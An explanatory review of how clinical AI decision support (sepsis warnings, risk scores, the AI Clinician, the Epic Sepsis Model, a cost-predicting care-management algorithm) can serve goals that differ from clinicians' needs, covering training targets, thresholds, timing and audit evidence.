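# Clinical AI decision support: how its goals and design come apart from clinicians' needs and local workflow

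## What clinical decision support is and whose goals it serves

Clinical decision support is software that uses a patient's data to give a clinician a suggestion, a risk score or a warning. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) traces it to the 1970s, when the programs were slow to use, cut off from other hospital software and mostly confined to universities. Today clinicians usually encounter it inside the electronic health record, the software in which a clinic stores patients' data and staff write notes and orders. Many newer systems learn from past patients' data, and some predict illness well. A system that predicts well can still fail clinicians because its developers trained it for a different goal from the clinicians' own, or designed it for a way of working that the clinic does not have.

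### One visit, and the software along the way

Clinical decision support can assist at several points when, for example, a 70-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department with a fever, a cough and some confusion. While a nurse takes her history, software can already summarise years of old notes or rate how urgent her case is. If the doctor suspects pneumonia, a diagnostic system can list other possible diagnoses. When the doctor orders blood tests, a rule can flag one that the laboratory already ran that morning. Sutton and colleagues report that a children's heart intensive care unit used a similar rule to restrict the scheduling of common blood panels to a 24-hour interval. The projected saving was $717,538 a year, with no rise in deaths or length of stay.

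The most familiar kind of support checks each newly prescribed drug against the patient's allergies, her other medicines and the usual dose. If she stays overnight, a monitoring system can recalculate her risk of getting worse as new readings arrive. Another tool can suggest the diagnosis codes for her bill.

Clinical decision support depends on what staff have entered in the record, and where. Sutton and colleagues describe a system that reminded staff to vaccinate patients whose spleen had been removed, since these patients catch certain infections more easily. The system checked each patient's problem list for the operation, but 71 percent of patients with the word "splenectomy" somewhere in their record did not have it on that list.

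### From written rules to language models

The vaccination reminder belongs to the oldest generation of decision support, in which people write the rules by hand in the form "IF the record shows this, THEN display that." The input is a few coded entries, such as a drug name or a laboratory value, and the output is usually a fixed message. MYCIN and DXplain, two early diagnostic programs, worked this way. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* attributes their limited impact to rules that were hard to maintain, scale and adapt. *Large language models and conditional rules in clinical decision support systems* explains that rules also take up clinicians' time, because clinicians have to help developers extract, evaluate and validate them, often over several rounds. Even so, most decision support is rule-based, according to *Computerized decision support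 for antimicrobial prescribing*.

Second-generation systems learn from data instead of following rules written by people. Developers give a machine learning program the records of many past patients, along with what happened to each, and the program finds patterns that link the two. The training target is the quantity that developers fit the model to predict or maximise. The model takes in structured data such as age, vital signs and test results, and typically outputs a number, such as a 12 percent risk of sepsis within four hours. Errors in a patient's record can make that number wrong. *Task-Technology Fit of Artificial Intelligence-based clinical decision support systems* (Parsons, Zuiderwijk and colleagues, 2025), a review of 21 interview-based and similar studies, quotes a hospital clinician who had seen staff record a temperature of 20.

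Large language models, the third generation, take in free text. *A roadmap for medical large language models* describes how they can read a doctor's notes, summarise a long record, point out conflicting information and propose diagnoses. Their output is readable prose, which makes errors easy to miss. Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Algorithm to Bedside* that these models can leave out information or make it up, in sentences as fluent as the correct ones.

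### Who wants what from a sepsis warning

The woman with the fever may have sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's extreme response to an infection damages its own organs. The World Health Organization's fact sheet *Sepsis* (2024) reports an estimated 48.9 million cases and 11 million deaths worldwide, about a fifth of all deaths. Treatment works best early, yet the common signs (fever, a fast heart rate, confusion) also occur in much less dangerous illnesses. An early, accurate warning would therefore be valuable, but people in and around the hospital want somewhat different things from it.

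The patient wants to survive and to avoid drugs she does not need. Her doctor has to decide whether to start antibiotics now, which depends on how likely sepsis is. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) advise antibiotics within one hour for a patient without shock who probably has sepsis. If sepsis is only possible, they advise investigating quickly and giving antibiotics within three hours if the concern persists. If infection is unlikely, they advise holding off and continuing to watch the patient. One reason to wait is that some antibiotics deplete healthy gut bacteria, with worse outcomes later, as Hallie Prescott, a lead author of the guidelines, told CHEST Physician in *Updated sepsis guidelines balance rapid treatment initiation, antibiotic stewardship*. A useful warning would help this doctor tell probable sepsis from possible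 sepsis.

A nurse is often the first to deal with a warning. Abdelqader and colleagues imagine a nurse who, after three sepsis alerts in one shift, gets a 2 AM page from an algorithm about a patient who has no fever and looks well. Each alert takes the nurse away from another patient, so the nurse wants fewer and better alerts. But nurses can also want a risk score for reasons that doctors may not share. In the review by Parsons and colleagues, one nurse thought a tool that predicted heart attacks could help nurses justify keeping a patient whom doctors were keen to send home.

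US hospital managers also have a financial reason to care about sepsis. Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, measures whether hospitals carry out a set list of sepsis steps, such as repeating a lactate blood test when the first result is high. The measure, SEP-1, is "all or nothing", as Healio's *Changes to SEP-1 sepsis management bundle spark concern among experts* (2023) explains, so a hospital that misses one step gets no credit for that patient. SEP-1 counted towards Medicare payment adjustments for discharges from October 2025 to September 2026. The Quality Reporting Center's *Fiscal Year 2026 Hospital Value-Based Purchasing Program Quick Reference Guide* (2023) put the achievement threshold at about 60 percent compliance and the benchmark at about 84 percent. Managers therefore have reason to want a warning that starts the checklist on time for every patient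 the measure might include. However, Becker's Hospital Review's *SEP-1 does not affect mortality, study suggests* reports on an analysis of 17 observational studies that found limited evidence of lower mortality.

The insurer cares about which patients count as having sepsis. Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Nebraska's *Billing for Sepsis* (2025) uses the narrower Sepsis-3 definition, which requires life-threatening organ dysfunction, and subjects sepsis claims to case-by-case review. Medicare still applies the older, broader Sepsis-2 definition (Anishchenko and Murphy, *HHS's Increasing Focus on Sepsis*, 2026), so the same patient, with the same test results, can have sepsis for one payer and not for the other. Hospitals can bill for more cases under the broader definition. The US health department's inspector general planned a study of this billing, and the plan, *Medicare Inpatient Hospital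 Billing for Sepsis* (HHS-OIG, 2024), cites concerns that hospitals may be taking advantage of the broader definition.

Vendors have to sell the product, so they do best with one model that runs in many hospitals, uses data that all of them already record, and has a performance figure that impresses buyers. They also have reason to limit their liability. Abdelqader and colleagues observe that vendors disclaim responsibility in their terms of service, while the clinician who signs the order remains accountable whether they follow the advice or reject it. Abdelqader and colleagues also note that clinicians rarely have a say in the purchase.

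All of these people want to prevent deaths from sepsis, and their goals often agree. Their goals differ in uncertain cases, where someone has to do extra work or take a risk. *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, a review of health professionals' views, reports that hospital leaders appealed for sepsis decision support, while some professionals complained of frequent false alarms.

### How a system can miss its user

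A goal mismatch is a difference between what the system optimises and what its user wants to achieve. For example, a model trained on billing codes predicts which patients the hospital will bill for sepsis, but the doctor wants to know who needs antibiotics.

Other failures involve workflow, the order, timing and division of tasks in a particular place of care. *Generative artificial intelligence in graduate medical education* describes a common framework for decision support, the "five rights," under which a system has to get five things right: what information it gives, who receives it, the format, the channel and the timing. A system that doesn't fit the workflow fails on one or more of these because it requires input or gives output at a time, in a form or to a person that the work does not allow for. *Design and Implementation of a Real-time Monitoring Platform for Optimal Sepsis Care*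 reports that the designers of one emergency department's paging system wanted to alert bedside nurses about sepsis care but could not, because the nurses carried no pagers. Designers who assume an orderly, textbook sequence of steps can easily overlook a detail like this.

A context mismatch occurs when the advice does not account for local resources, rules, finances or patients. For example, a dosing tool might recommend an amount of a drug that the hospital's pharmacy cannot readily supply.

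One failure can involve all three. Suppose a model trained to predict billing codes flags a patient who looks well, pages a nurse who has no authority to order antibiotics, and recommends a transfer to an intensive care unit that has no free bed. A better training target would fix only the first problem.

### Why use is not the same as benefit

When staff ignore a decision support system, getting them to use it more may not improve their performance. Goodhue and Thompson (1995) argued in *Task-Technology Fit and Individual Performance*, a study of office computing, that a technology improves a person's performance only if the person uses it and it fits their tasks. They defined task-technology fit as the degree to which a technology helps a person do their tasks. Fit depends on the task, the technology and the person, so the same risk score might help a night doctor who has never met the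 patient but add nothing for a colleague who has treated her all week.

Data from more than 600 people in two companies gave the model moderate support. According to *Task-Technology Fit*, Newcastle University's overview of the theory, fit accounted for 14 percent of the variation in perceived performance, while use accounted for only 4 percent. Perceived performance is weak evidence of how well people actually worked.

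Goodhue (2007), in *Comment on Benbasat and Barki's “Quo Vadis TAM” article*, describes a study of US tax agents by Brian Pentland that used objective measures instead. The agents liked their new audit software and many used it heavily, but overall use had no link to performance. Agents who used the word processor and tax calculator more tended to perform better, while those who used the database and spreadsheet more tended to perform worse. Goodhue also cites an experiment in which people passed up a decision rule that suited their task and chose a what-if tool that did not. Whether people choose a tool is therefore an unreliable guide to whether it suits their task.

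Using clinical decision support in a hospital can do direct harm. Parsons and colleagues stress the danger of over-reliance, which means accepting a system's output when it is wrong. A hospital that tracks only how often staff follow the advice would count these errors as successes.

### Accuracy, and where to set the alarm

Researchers use four terms to report how well a warning works. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the system flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, which is what a nurse experiences during a shift. The alert threshold is the risk score above which the system sends an alert.

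A system can have high sensitivity and specificity and still give mostly false alarms, because positive predictive value also depends on how common the condition is. WHO estimates that 15 of every 1,000 hospital patients develop sepsis as a complication of their care. A warning with 80 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity would catch 12 of those 15 patients. It would also flag about 98 of the 985 who do not have the condition, so only about one alert in nine would be correct.

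Lowering the threshold catches more sick patients but produces more false alarms. The right threshold can't be determined by statistics alone, because the two kinds of error affect different people. Abdelqader and colleagues note that a false sepsis alert takes up nursing time and exposes patients to antibiotics, while a missed case may result in death. False alarms also contribute to alert fatigue, in which clinicians who see too many unimportant alerts start to dismiss important ones too. Whoever sets the threshold is choosing between the goals of the people described above, even if they don't intend to.

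### Where the evidence comes from

Researchers look for mismatches in several ways. They can audit a system by comparing its output with patients' records or expert judgement. An audit can count misses and false alarms over thousands of patients, but records seldom show why a nurse dismissed an alert. Observers who spend weeks in a clinic can often see why, but they can cover only a few sites. Researchers also use interviews and surveys to ask clinicians for their reasons, though what clinicians say may differ from what they do on a busy day.

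In experiments with test cases, clinicians judge the same patients, presented on paper or on screen, using different versions of a tool. This isolates the effect of the design but leaves out the pressure of other patients waiting for care. Trials in live care come closest to measuring benefit, especially when they randomly assign which patients or wards get the system. But a trial that finds no benefit may not show whether the model or the workflow was at fault.

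Direct evidence on workflow is scarce. Xu, Veillard and Kong (2026), in *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, charted 275 publications on health care AI and found workflow or process measures in only 13. They used keyword rules to narrow more than 43,000 search results, so the exact share is uncertain.

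## How the goal a system is trained on departs from what clinicians need

Before a doctor sees a risk score, developers have decided what the model should predict, which records it should learn from and what counts as a good result. Someone has also decided how high the score must be to trigger an alert and when the alert appears. Any of these decisions can make the system serve a goal other than the clinician's, often without lowering its measured accuracy.

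### Ranking by risk and ranking by benefit

Most predictive models estimate how likely an event is, such as death, sepsis or a return to hospital. But a clinician with one free bed wants to know which patient would benefit most from it.

A model can predict the risk of death correctly and still rank patients poorly for treatment, because the patients at highest risk may not benefit most. Suppose a treatment cuts patient A's risk of death from 80 percent to 78 percent, and patient B's from 30 percent to 10 percent. A model that ranks patients by risk would put A first, even though B would benefit more. Treating 100 patients like B would prevent 20 deaths, compared with two for 100 patients like A.

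Statisticians distinguish risk from benefit using two possible outcomes for each patient, Y(0) without the treatment and Y(1) with it. Risk is the expected value of Y(0), given the patient's record. Benefit is the expected difference between Y(0) and Y(1). Nobody can observe both outcomes in the same person, so developers must estimate benefit by comparing treated patients with similar untreated ones, ideally in a randomised trial. Risk is much easier to estimate, because a hospital can often fit a model to records it already has.

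*Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2024) compares choosing people by risk, the easier target to predict, with choosing them by expected benefit. It reanalyses five randomised trials, on subjects from job training to acupuncture for headaches. In most of them, people at higher risk benefited more on average, but benefits varied widely in ways that risk did not explain. Sharma and Wilder then gave their model part of the outcomes in advance, to imitate very accurate estimates of benefit. With these estimates, choosing people by benefit worked much better than choosing by risk, even for a policymaker who gives extra weight to the worst off. However, the data from most of the trials were not good enough to produce such accurate estimates.

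The patients at highest risk are sometimes not those who benefit most from an intervention. *The High-benefit Approach* (Inoue, 2025) describes a reanalysis of a large trial of intensive blood pressure control. The treatment cut cardiovascular risk by an estimated 9.4 percentage points among people whom a model expected to benefit, compared with 1.7 points among people with a systolic pressure of 130 or more, the usual high-risk group. *A Causal Machine Learning Framework for Predicting Preventable Hospital Readmissions* (2020) reports that a programme to prevent readmissions had its largest effect on patients at low to moderate risk.

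Risk can also be a good guide to benefit. If a drug removes a quarter of everyone's risk, patient A's falls by 20 points and patient B's by 7.5, so ranking by risk and ranking by benefit both put A first. *Individualized treatment effect was predicted best by modeling baseline risk* (2022) presents simulated trials in which absolute benefit rises with risk. A hospital therefore has to find out whether this is true of its own treatment.

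*Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* (Sheth, Anders and colleagues, 2026) compared the two rankings in live care. The study took place in a Washington State outreach service for adults on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. The service's community health workers, pharmacists and therapists contact patients to help with medicines, appointments and housing. All the clinics first ranked patients by their risk of an emergency visit or hospital stay. One group of clinics then switched to ranking the same high-risk patients by how much the service would probably reduce those visits. Staff received a monthly list without knowing which method had produced it. Across 9,266 patients, the switch was associated with 92 fewer visits per 1,000 patient-months. Sheth and colleagues explain that the rankings might differ because, for example,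 a comatose patient on a ventilator has high expected costs but can gain little from outreach, while timely help may prevent a crisis for someone who has just started insulin.

The clinics did not switch at random, and several of the researchers work for Waymark, the company that provides the service. Waymark earns its money from reducing hospital and emergency visits, the same benefit that the model predicts. Patients may care more about pain or breathlessness, which the model leaves out. A poor measure of benefit produces a poor ranking, just as a model that uses cost as a proxy for illness ranks patients by spending rather than by how sick they are.

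*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that there can also be moral reasons to help the people at highest risk even when others would gain more. A hospital might reasonably choose patient A for such reasons, but it should make that choice knowingly, and a risk score doesn't show that there is a choice to make.

### What past treatment hides

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. (The AUC here is the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to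 a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.) But another program in the project, which produced readable rules, had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

In the records, pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment was very effective. The program had therefore learned the risk for asthma patients who receive intensive care. A doctor deciding whether to admit a patient with asthma needs to know the risk if the patient goes home, which is much higher. A hospital that followed the program could have sent home the patients who most needed to stay.

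More testing on similar records would not have revealed the problem, because asthma patients in those records had received the same intensive care and a model that used the asthma pattern would have scored better. The researchers noticed the problem because they could read the rule. They assumed that the neural networks had learned it too, and worried about other patterns that nobody could see. For example, pregnant women might also have done well because of aggressive treatment. The team chose logistic regression for use with patients because they could correct its asthma weight by hand.

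Caruana and colleagues later fitted a newer type of readable model to 14,199 patient records from the project. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk of death, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care. Deciding which of these effects to remove from the model takes medical knowledge, because an effect of treatment and a protective condition look the same in the data.

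Records of past treatment can also make a useful therapy look harmful. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of severely ill sepsis patients, who receive fluids earlier than healthier patients and still do worse. An analysis that does not account for how ill they were could attribute their worse outcomes to the early fluids.

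### Predictions that come true because doctors act on them

Once doctors start using a model, their decisions affect the records later used to judge it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients near the end of life, because of its side effects. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and gives radiotherapy only to patients with the best predicted survival, who are those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds it from the patients it would have helped.

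An example with invented numbers shows why an accuracy check would miss the harm. Suppose radiotherapy raises six-month survival from 20 to 40 percent for patients with fast-growing tumours and doesn't change it for other patients.

| | Before: everyone treated | After: only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors among 100 patients with slow-growing tumours | 60 | 60 |
| Survivors among 100 patients with fast-growing tumours | 40 | 20 |
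| Total survivors | 100 | 80 |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The model predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will do badly. The centre's new policy makes that prediction more accurate, so the model looks better than before even though twenty more patients die.

An effective warning can make a system look less accurate. If doctors treat flagged patients early and prevent their deaths, those patients will look like false alarms in the records and the AUC may fall. A hospital that monitors only accuracy might then withdraw a system that was saving lives.

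Calibration, another common check, has a similar weakness. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 30 percent of the patients to whom it gives a 30 percent risk go on to have the event. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has not improved treatment decisions. Either doctors treated the same patients as before, or they changed treatment only where it made no difference. The proof assumes a single yes-or-no patient characteristic and that doctors previously treated everybody or nobody, so it does not carry over directly to a hospital. Still, it is a good reason to measure patients' outcomes as well as the model's accuracy. The researchers recommend giving the model to a random selection of caregivers and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. They found that guidance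 from US and European drug regulators on monitoring such software concentrated on predictive performance.

### Rewarding survival: the AI Clinician

Some systems recommend a treatment instead of predicting an event. The AI Clinician, which researchers at Imperial College London and elsewhere developed, recommends doses for sepsis patients in intensive care. When sepsis lowers a patient's blood pressure, doctors can give fluid into a vein, a vasopressor (a drug that narrows the blood vessels), or both. Traditionally they aim for a mean arterial pressure above 65 mmHg, start with fluid and add a vasopressor if the pressure stays low. *Artificial intelligence in health care* says that doctors still debate how to balance the two, and that a single pressure target increasingly looks wrong for sepsis.

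Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, used reinforcement learning, in which a program looks for the policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) that earns the most reward over a series of decisions. The researchers took the records of 17,083 intensive care admissions at one teaching hospital and divided each into four-hour steps. At every step, they assigned the patient to one of 750 states based on 48 variables, including vital signs and test results. They sorted fluid doses and vasopressor doses into five levels each, which gave 25 combinations. From the records, they estimated how likely each combination was to move a patient from one state to another. The program gained 100 points if the patient was alive after 90 days and lost 100 if the patient had died. It then calculated which combination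 had the highest expected reward in each state.

The researchers tested the resulting policy on records from 128 other hospitals, where they had to use survival in hospital as the outcome instead of 90-day survival. They estimated the policy's value at 84.5 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' actual treatment. The policy favoured less fluid and more vasopressor. Patients whose actual doses came close to its recommendations had the lowest death rate. But all of this evidence came from doses that doctors had chosen for their own reasons, without the AI Clinician's advice.

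To score a policy that nobody had used, the researchers gave the most weight to patients whose doctors had made the choices the policy recommends. Few patients' treatment follows a policy's recommendations for long. If the policy and the doctor agree at 80 percent of decisions, independently each time, they agree on all 18 decisions in a 72-hour record for less than 2 percent of patients. Gottesman and colleagues, who include three of the AI Clinician's creators, found that when one policy was evaluated on 3,855 sepsis patients, the effective sample size was only a few dozen. They conclude that the method is more reliable for refining existing practice than for discovering new treatments.

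Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed that in the original AI Clinician paper, a policy of giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors. They attributed this to how the evaluation weights cases. A difficult case receives almost no weight if the AI Clinician's advice differs from the doctors' decisions, so a death that counts against the doctors may not count against the AI.

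Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that the method can only score a no-drug policy on patients who received no drugs, and that these patients are the healthiest. They argued that the AI Clinician could not have benefited in the same way because it recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. This defence is reasonable, but it also confirms that a policy's score can depend heavily on which patients' treatment matches it.

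The two groups also disagreed about the reward. Fluids and vasopressors keep blood pressure up while other treatment works on the infection. A doctor therefore wants the patient to have acceptable blood pressure in the next hour as well as to be alive in three months, but the AI Clinician received no reward for blood pressure. Jeter and colleagues built their own version from 5,366 patients and showed a case in which it recommended no treatment for hours while the patient's pressure was below 65. Komorowski and colleagues objected that this was a different model, trained on different patients, and that one selected case proves little.

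They defended 90-day survival as the outcome that "matters to patients". Earlier trials had found that improving short-term measures such as urine output or oxygen levels can worsen long-term survival, and that different blood pressure targets made no difference to mortality. Gottesman and colleagues similarly argue that a program rewarded only for blood pressure might give harmful amounts of vasopressor. Survival is the better goal, but it is a weak signal about any single dose because so much else happens to a patient in 90 days. A reward for blood pressure gives quicker feedback, but improving blood pressure may not help the patient live.

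The four-hour steps cause a more practical problem because, within one step, a patient's blood pressure can collapse, a doctor can start a vasopressor and the pressure can recover. A summary of those four hours may show a normal pressure and a vasopressor, and the program could learn from this to give vasopressors to patients who do not need them. Komorowski and colleagues accepted that four hours was "quite coarse" and described it as a compromise with the available data. They also stressed that the system was far from ready for use with patients.

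These design choices affect the advice. *Is deep reinforcement learning ready for practical applications in healthcare* reports that, in a test of a related method for sepsis, changes to the reward, the length of the time steps or even the random starting point could significantly alter the recommended treatment. A doctor who sees only the final dose cannot tell that it depends on these settings. Later studies of how intensive care clinicians respond to such advice include *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023) and *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026).

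Developers can also choose a narrower target. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (2026) describes models that forecast how much fluid a patient will need, and others that estimate whether the patient will respond to fluid. Predicting the response is a narrower task than the AI Clinician's, but the doctor can soon see whether the prediction was right.

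### Ratings and exam scores

Language models also have training targets, though these are less obvious to the user. Developers usually train the model first to predict the next word in a very large amount of text, then adjust it towards answers that people or other models rate highly. To compare medical models, they often use scores on exam questions. They do not normally use patients' later health to train or compare the models.

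An exam question supplies the relevant facts and has one correct answer, but a doctor treating a 70-year-old woman with a fever has to work out which facts are missing, and the best decision may be to repeat a test in two hours. A rater who sees only the written answer cannot tell whether following it would have helped the patient, and may prefer an answer that sounds complete and confident.

Ratings also contain value judgements. Suppose one answer recommends antibiotics at once and another recommends waiting for more results. A rater who prefers the first has judged that a missed infection is worse than an unnecessary drug, at least in this case. The model is trained on that judgement, though the patient, her nurse and her insurer might each judge differently.

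*Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) argues that an AI system's task is often only part of what the clinician is trying to achieve. A wrong diagnosis from a model might still prompt a doctor to order a useful test. By the same reasoning, a correct diagnosis adds little if the doctor had already made it and needed help deciding what to do next.

### The threshold, and who answers the alerts

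Someone still has to decide how high a risk should be before anyone acts on it. Acting helps a patient who is ill and harms one who is not, so it is worthwhile when the chance of illness times the benefit is greater than the chance of no illness times the harm. Rearranging this gives a simple rule. Act when

risk > harm / (harm + benefit)

If the benefit of treating an ill patient is nine times the harm of treating a healthy one, the treatment threshold is a risk of illness of 1 / (1 + 9), or 10 percent. If the benefit is only four times the harm, the threshold is 20 percent. Two doctors who agree about a patient's risk can therefore still disagree about treatment. The threshold also depends on the action. A nurse's ten-minute check does much less harm than a course of antibiotics, so it makes sense at a lower risk. A hospital that uses a single alert to trigger both has probably set the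 wrong threshold for one of them.

The rule needs a well-calibrated risk estimate and an estimate of how much that particular patient would benefit. Using a fixed risk threshold assumes that everyone above it would benefit equally. Inoue warns that cut-offs such as a 20 percent ten-year cardiovascular risk may deny treatment to people below the threshold who would benefit.

To see what a threshold means for the staff, it helps to work out what share of alerts will be correct. With prevalence as the share of patients who are ill, the formula is

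positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

In a group of 1,000 patients, 2 percent of whom are ill, a system with 80 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity would flag 16 of the 20 ill patients and 98 of the 980 others. Of these 114 alerts, about 14 percent would be correct. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, checking them all would take staff 19 hours.

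On average, then, a flagged patient has a 14 percent chance of being ill. That would justify treatment for the doctor with a 10 percent threshold but not for the one with a 20 percent threshold. Patients who barely triggered the alert have a lower risk than that average, so even the first doctor should not treat every flagged patient automatically.

The system's usefulness also depends on whether staff have 19 hours to check the alerts. Suppose all 1,000 patients come through in one day and staff check the alerts in no particular order. The table compares the original threshold with a higher one, at which sensitivity falls to 50 percent and specificity rises to 98 percent.

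| Staff time for checking | Threshold | Alerts sent | Alerts checked | Ill patients found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 hours | Original | 114 | 114 | 16 |
| 5 hours | Original | 114 | 30 | About 4 |
| 5 hours | Higher | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| None | Either | 114 or 30 | 0 | 0 |

The model is the same in every row. A hospital with a dedicated team should prefer the original threshold, which finds six more ill patients than the higher one. A hospital that can spare five hours does better with the higher threshold, even though it makes the system less sensitive. Showing staff the scores so they can start with the highest would have much the same effect. On a ward where nobody has time to respond, the model is useless at any threshold. A vendor that reports only sensitivity and specificity leaves out information a manager needs to choose between these settings.

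The outreach service that Sheth and colleagues studied concentrated on the 30 percent of patients at highest risk because staff capacity was limited. This keeps the workload manageable, but the cut-off reflects the size of the team, and a patient just below it may need help as much as one just above.

### Warnings that come too late to help

A correct alert can come too late to help. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics at 9:00, the system sends an alert at 10:00, and the patient's record first meets the formal definition of sepsis at 11:00. An evaluation that measures from 11:00 would count the alert as an hour early, even though the doctor ordered treatment an hour before it arrived. Sivaraman and colleagues note that advice can look valuable in a study, where clinicians see it before they decide, but be unnecessary in practice if it appears after they have entered the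 order.

Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues write that early warning systems for sepsis, though generally accurate, have tended not to change treatment or outcomes. They suggest this may be partly because such systems can fail to give clinicians information that is both new and possible to act on. An earlier alert is more likely to be new, but the prediction is usually less certain because fewer test results are available.

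Researchers working with old records can also give a model information before doctors would have had it. The AI Clinician used some laboratory values that were not yet available when doctors made their decisions, as its creators acknowledged. In live use, the system would also have to wait for those results. Some sepsis scores depend on the doctor's own orders, which is one reason to compare the times of orders and alerts when auditing a system's records.

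## What audits of patient records and outputs show

Researchers who audit a system choose what to compare its output with, so they can test it against the clinician's goal as well as the developer's.

### A programme that predicted cost

Many US hospitals run care management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra help such as dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. Places are limited, so hospitals use software to find candidates. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) audited one widely used product, using its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked the doctors of those above the 55th to consider enrolling them.

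The software used a year of insurance claims, without race, to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. In the top 5 percent of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

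The two results are compatible because less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. Their costs were lower for surgery and specialists but higher for emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other obstacles to care, including transport, work, childcare, distrust and discrimination. A model that predicts cost accurately will reproduce the effects of these obstacles.

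The researchers then trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only the target. The table describes the 3 percent of patients whom each model ranked highest.

| Training target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
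| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients and found more of the illness, at the price of finding less of the spending. (The study's best-known figure, a rise from 17.7 to 46.5 percent, comes from a simulation. The researchers swapped healthier white patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it until the two were equally ill.)

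Doctors' judgement corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. That share would have been 18.3 percent if patients with similar scores had been picked at random, and 26.9 percent if those with the most predicted chronic conditions had been picked.

Cost was a defensible target for a programme partly meant to save money, but a poor one for a doctor who wanted to help the sickest patients. Even a count of illnesses is only a proxy for how much a patient would benefit.

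The software's maker repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found the same problem. Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health with cost cut this excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. In 2019 the maker and the researchers were working towards a version for release. Such checks are still uncommon. Xu and colleagues found explicit equity or subgroup analyses in only 20 of the 275 publications on health care AI that they reviewed.

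### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, a large vendor of electronic health records, released a sepsis warning called the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The first version calculates a score from 0 to 100 every 15 to 20 minutes. Epic defined sepsis by billing codes, which one of the model's critics at the University of Michigan called "imprecise" and not clinically meaningful, according to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

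Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, compared the Epic sepsis model's scores with the records of 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7 percent. At an alert threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18 percent of all stays but missed 67 percent of the sepsis cases. NEJM Journal Watch gives its positive predictive value as 12 percent. The AUC was 0.63, well below what Epic had reported.

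The model helps doctors only when it flags sepsis they would otherwise have treated late. It flagged 183 patients with sepsis who did not receive antibiotics in time, or 7 percent of the sepsis cases.

Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic objected to the researchers' choice of a low threshold. Epic said that a low threshold suits a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that doctors and nurses would need a higher one. Epic is right that the threshold should depend on who answers the alerts. But a higher threshold would have missed even more cases than the 67 percent missed at the lower one, and changing the threshold does not change the AUC. Epic also pointed out that the 183 patients might otherwise have been missed. Flagging them is a benefit if someone acts on those alerts, which are mixed in with nearly 6,800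 others.

The problem extended beyond Michigan. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* found that several of Epic's models had lower and more variable accuracy in outside studies than in Epic's own.

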